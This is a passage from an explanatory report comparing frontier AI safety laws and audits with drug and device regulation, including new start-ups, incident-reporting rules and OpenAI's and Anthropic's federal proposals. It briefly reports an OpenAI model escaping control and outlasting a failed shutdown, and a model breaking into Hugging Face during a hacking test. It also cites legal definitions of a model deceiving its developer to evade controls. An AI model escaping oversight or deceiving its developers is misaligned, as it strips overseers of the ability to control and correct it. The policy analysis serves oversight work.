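Published papers on drug trials often left out the sponsor's right to review or block them. Apollo's terms with OpenAI guard against a similar omission by letting Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what restrictions applied. Assessors still depend on the companies, though. Few organisations can do this work, METR now does it at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company may not invite back an assessor that embarrasses it.

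### The newest frontier start-ups

Several young companies that have raised billions of dollars also want to build frontier models. Among them, Safe Superintelligence has the most explicit safety mission. Ilya Sutskever, who had jointly led OpenAI's disbanded team on controlling future AI, founded it in June 2024. In its founding statement, the company promised to advance its models' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It also argued that a single goal and no product cycle would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

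The company's business plan is based on the carried-norms view, and outsiders can hardly test it. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* puts the company's funding at about $8 billion and its staff at around 50, and notes that it deliberately releases nothing. Without products, the company has no customers to satisfy, but it also has no releases that would prompt a system card or an outside test. Its investors are the outsiders best placed to ask what it has found.

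Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, promised at its launch in 2025 to keep a high safety bar and to share code, data and model specifications with outside safety researchers. Reflection AI promised the same year to test its models' abilities and risks before release. Many companies make general promises like these, which set no thresholds. Neither company was among the twelve that had a safety framework in December 2025.

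They may need one less for now. FutureSearch reports that Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, ranked thirteenth of about a hundred on an independent index when it came out. Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scored 30 when the fifth-best model scored 54. FutureSearch doesn't expect any of the three to reach the frontier before about 2031, although its margins of error are wide. But Reflection publishes its weights, so anyone can download and alter its models, and it cannot withdraw a model if a later test finds a dangerous ability. It will therefore need to have a threshold and a test in place before it releases a dangerous model, while a company that keeps its weights private can still cut off access after release.

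## Which rules from medicine would fit frontier AI

AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks themselves and faced no fine for ignoring them, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since turned parts of the frameworks into legal duties. Some of these duties resemble the rules for drugs and medical devices.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

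New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definitions. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

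The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Companies must comply with the act but can choose whether to sign the code. The code's safety chapter applies only to makers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

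### Approval before sale

The FDA can refuse a drug, which gives it influence over every test that comes before the decision. No AI law gives a regulator that power. The three American states let a company publish its report on a new model on the day of release. New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about the model.

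The EU code is stricter. A company that signs it must assess a model's risks, release the model only if it finds them acceptable, and justify that decision in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. But the company still decides whether to release the model, and its report can arrive on release day, or up to 15 business days later if the office believes the company is acting in good faith and has already received an interim version.

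The Commission can step in afterwards. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, require new safeguards, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers may be enough for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off. They do little for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

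### Registering tests before they start

Public registers list clinical trials whether or not the sponsor reports a result, which let Goldacre and colleagues count the unreported trials. The AI laws require companies to report results but not to register tests in advance. In the three states, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside involvement. The EU code requires far more detail, including at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but companies send most of it to the AI Office in confidence.

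Selective reporting can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time, so a company that runs it once has a 30% chance of a falsely reassuring result. If the company runs five versions of the test, and their errors are independent, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one reassuring result (1 − 0.7^5). It could publish that one and leave out the rest, but a register of tests would let readers see that it had run five.

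Developers run too many tests during training to register them all, so a workable register could be limited to the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Before each one, the company would file the model version, the method and the result that would count as crossing. If publishing the method would help attackers, a regulator could keep the entry private and release only the number of tests. Illinois already requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier to compare with such a register.

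### Boards that can stop a trial

Many large drug trials have an independent monitoring committee. Its members can see which patients are doing badly while the researchers still don't know who received the drug, and they can recommend stopping the trial under rules the sponsor wrote before it began. An ethics committee can also withdraw its approval. So the people who most want the trial to succeed aren't the only ones who judge whether it is safe to continue.

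No AI law requires an outside body that can stop a training run. Under the EU code, a committee of the company's board, or another independent body, normally oversees risk, and the executive who monitors it must not also run research or products. The states require large developers to describe their internal governance but don't specify what it should be. OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a release, but that power comes from the company's agreement with two attorneys general. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can report what they find but can't order a halt.

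A committee that meets once a month would also be too slow. In September, OpenAI's escaped model kept running for hours after the first alert because the automatic shutdown failed. Engineers would need to stop a run immediately under rules agreed in advance, and an AI version of the trial committee would then decide whether the run could restart. The committee would need its own analysts, or it might accept a company's explanation of an accident too quickly, as the FDA seems to have done with Juno.

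### Inspected quality systems

FDA inspectors can compare a device maker's records with its product. Illinois has come closest to requiring this for AI. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state to require independent safety audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and lists any serious departures from the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

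Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the company still chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit. They recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, for all frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

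Grading audits would help because "audited" can mean anything from running a few tests through the public version of a model to interviewing staff and reading the records of a release decision. If every audit carried a level, customers and insurers could tell how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues also want limits on staff moving between audit firms and AI companies, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises auditors of American listed companies. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from the extra demand, though the proposal would also subject those organisations to more scrutiny.

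Auditors also need a standard to check against. Device makers have to meet a common one, ISO 13485, but in the three states the main standard is each company's own safety framework. The states require a large developer to follow that framework, so a company that exceeds its own published limit, as xAI did in August 2025, now risks a fine in California. But this gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise that a company "may consider" a pause is harder to break than a promise to pause. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

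The EU code covers some of what the states leave open. Each of a company's danger levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Testers need relevant qualifications and enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. Companies must keep their main technical records for ten years after a model's release. The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company could run such a survey as a formality, but it would have difficulty explaining poor results to a regulator.

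### Reporting harm after sale

Drug companies have to report serious side effects after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare ones. Lawmakers have copied this duty into the AI laws more readily than any other, but the laws differ on which harms companies must report.

California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois give 72 hours. All three require a warning to the relevant authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. Catastrophic harm also counts, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls counts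 too, if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The EU code covers much more. A company has two days to report that its model helped cause a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. It must report even if the model's role was indirect or is only reasonably suspected.

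Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A company that reasonably suspected such a link would have ten days to report it under the EU code. The state laws probably wouldn't require a report, because the death of one user doesn't meet their definition of a catastrophe and nobody had lost control of the model. The Hugging Face break-in in July probably falls outside the state definitions too, since it injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability. It looks like a serious breach under the code, but it isn't clear that the code covers a model its maker never meant to release.

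The FDA also publishes many of the reports it receives about side effects and device faults, so researchers can look for patterns across manufacturers. AI incident reports to the three states are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public will get only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of an escape could help someone repeat it. But a rival company whose model has the same fault may not find out in time to fix it.

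### A start-up with a frontier model

Suppose a start-up has 100 employees, $3 billion from investors and revenue of $40 million last year. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it in all three states and in Europe. Under the states' definitions, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. The table shows which duties apply to it once the New York and Illinois laws are fully in force.

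| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fuller report to the AI Office, with less detail allowed for small firms |
| Write and follow a safety framework | Large only | Large only | Large only | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk tests | Large only | Large only | Large only | Yes, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
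| Send regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | Large only | Large only | No separate summary |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days |
| Bring in outsiders | No | No | Yearly audit, large only | Outside testers, if it can find qualified ones |
| Face the law's main fines | Large only | Large only | Large only | Yes |

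The basic facts include the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but nothing about danger. The start-up also must not make seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it can't punish its safety staff for reporting a serious danger. But in all three states, the clauses that set the main fines apply only to large developers, so the state attorney general could not use them to fine the start-up for hiding an incident.

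In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act applies based on the model, not the company's sales. As passed in 2024, it presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American figure. The start-up would probably count as a small company, so under the code it could shorten its report and have one board member, rather than a committee, oversee risk. It would still need a framework and a full risk assessment. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% would be just over $1 million, so the €15 million limit would apply.

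California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier". But the start-up in the example is at the frontier, and only its revenue is small. Because the threshold depends on the previous year's revenue, the start-up could earn $2 billion in 2028 and not count as large until 2029. If a large company bought it, the start-up would probably count as large at once, because affiliates' revenue is included. A licence-and-hire deal like Google's with Character.AI might not make it count as large, since it would remain a separate company. Safe Superintelligence could stay below the threshold as long as it has no revenue.

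In medicine, small companies need the same permission to test a treatment as large ones. Juno had no product on the market, but it needed the same permission to test JCAR015 as Novartis needed for Kymriah. The FDA helps small companies in other ways, such as waiving the fee for a first drug application. A similar approach for AI would apply the same safety duties to every model above a given level of ability and subsidise the cost for companies with little revenue.

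New York's RAISE Act also exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI, whereas the NIH guidelines were binding on universities and voluntary for companies. A university group that trained a frontier model would therefore take on new duties when it founded a company, although most of those duties would not apply until the company had $500 million in sales.

### The argument over approval

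*Safe before sale*, a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues for FDA-style oversight of AI. A developer knows far more about its model than any regulator does. If the developer has to prove the model safe before selling it, it must hand over its evidence, and the regulator learns from each application what to ask the next company. If the regulator instead has to prove the model dangerous after release, it starts with much less information, and millions of people may already depend on the product.

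Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI meets the conditions that make approval work for drugs. The lack of an agreed measure of safety is probably the most serious problem. A cancer trial can count the patients whose tumours shrink, but there is no similar count for an AI model. The EU code accepts a risk estimate as loose as "moderate". Without a standard, a regulator has to either trust the company or refuse approval for reasons the company could not have foreseen.

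Approval of frontier models could begin with some narrower questions that measurement can answer, such as how long skilled attackers need to get weapons instructions past a model's safeguards. American drug regulation also started with part of the problem. From 1938 companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but Congress did not make them prove that it worked until 1962.

Approval before sale also comes too late for models that companies use internally before release, or never release at all. The model that broke into Hugging Face was one of these. But the FDA can also stop a drug trial before it starts. The AI equivalent would be requiring permission to begin a very large training run, or to give a new model access to the company's own systems. The state laws already require large developers to send officials a summary of dangers from internal use, normally every three months,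 though a model can change a lot between reports.

Models also change after release, while every batch of a drug should be the same. The FDA has faced this problem with medical AI and can now clear a plan for future changes along with the device. Under the EU code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case must finish a new assessment before the changed version goes on sale. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse when the facts behind them change. This problem looks manageable, although in the American states the company largely decides which changes are big enough to need a new report.

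Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, and those people or their doctors can weigh the benefit against the risk. An AI model might save a million programmers an hour a day and also help a criminal shut down a hospital. The hospital's patients never agreed to that risk and may never learn which model the attacker used. User reports would not reveal such a case, so the code directs companies to search police reports, news stories and incident databases for signs that their models were involved. This strengthens the argument for a public decision before release, because neither the company nor its customers bear the harm. It also makes the decision harder, because there is no group of patients in whom to measure the harm.

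Costly rules favour large companies. A $2 million audit costs 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 5% for one with $40 million. An approval system could therefore leave the market to the few companies that can afford it. Exempting small companies avoids this but leaves some frontier models almost unregulated. Public money could solve both problems, and the cost to taxpayers would be modest because there are so few frontier developers.

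### OpenAI's blueprint and a critic's reading

In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for an American federal law that would make the main duties in the three state laws national and override the states' own rules on the same risks. Large developers would have yearly audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would test every frontier model before release.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, found that CAISI could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without the result, so the rule's strength would depend on the agency's staffing. Khan also noted that no agreed tests exist for two of the main dangers in the blueprint, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. CAISI would develop those tests with the companies it was evaluating.

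American drug law once had a similar deadline. Under the 1938 act, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries. The FDA could at least refuse a drug during the 60 days, a power OpenAI did not propose giving CAISI.

Khan was also concerned that auditors under the blueprint would check whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were fair. Illinois does better because its auditors see the unredacted documents. Khan compared the audits and tests to a tollbooth for a start-up about to reach the frontier, since OpenAI had not specified where the threshold would be or who would pay. She suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might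 be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a different one, modelled on aviation. Under it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This power is much closer to the FDA's, but it depends on the same tests, many of which don't exist yet. Khan's main warning about OpenAI's plan was that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop its methods. In the meantime, companies could have fewer legal duties than they have now.
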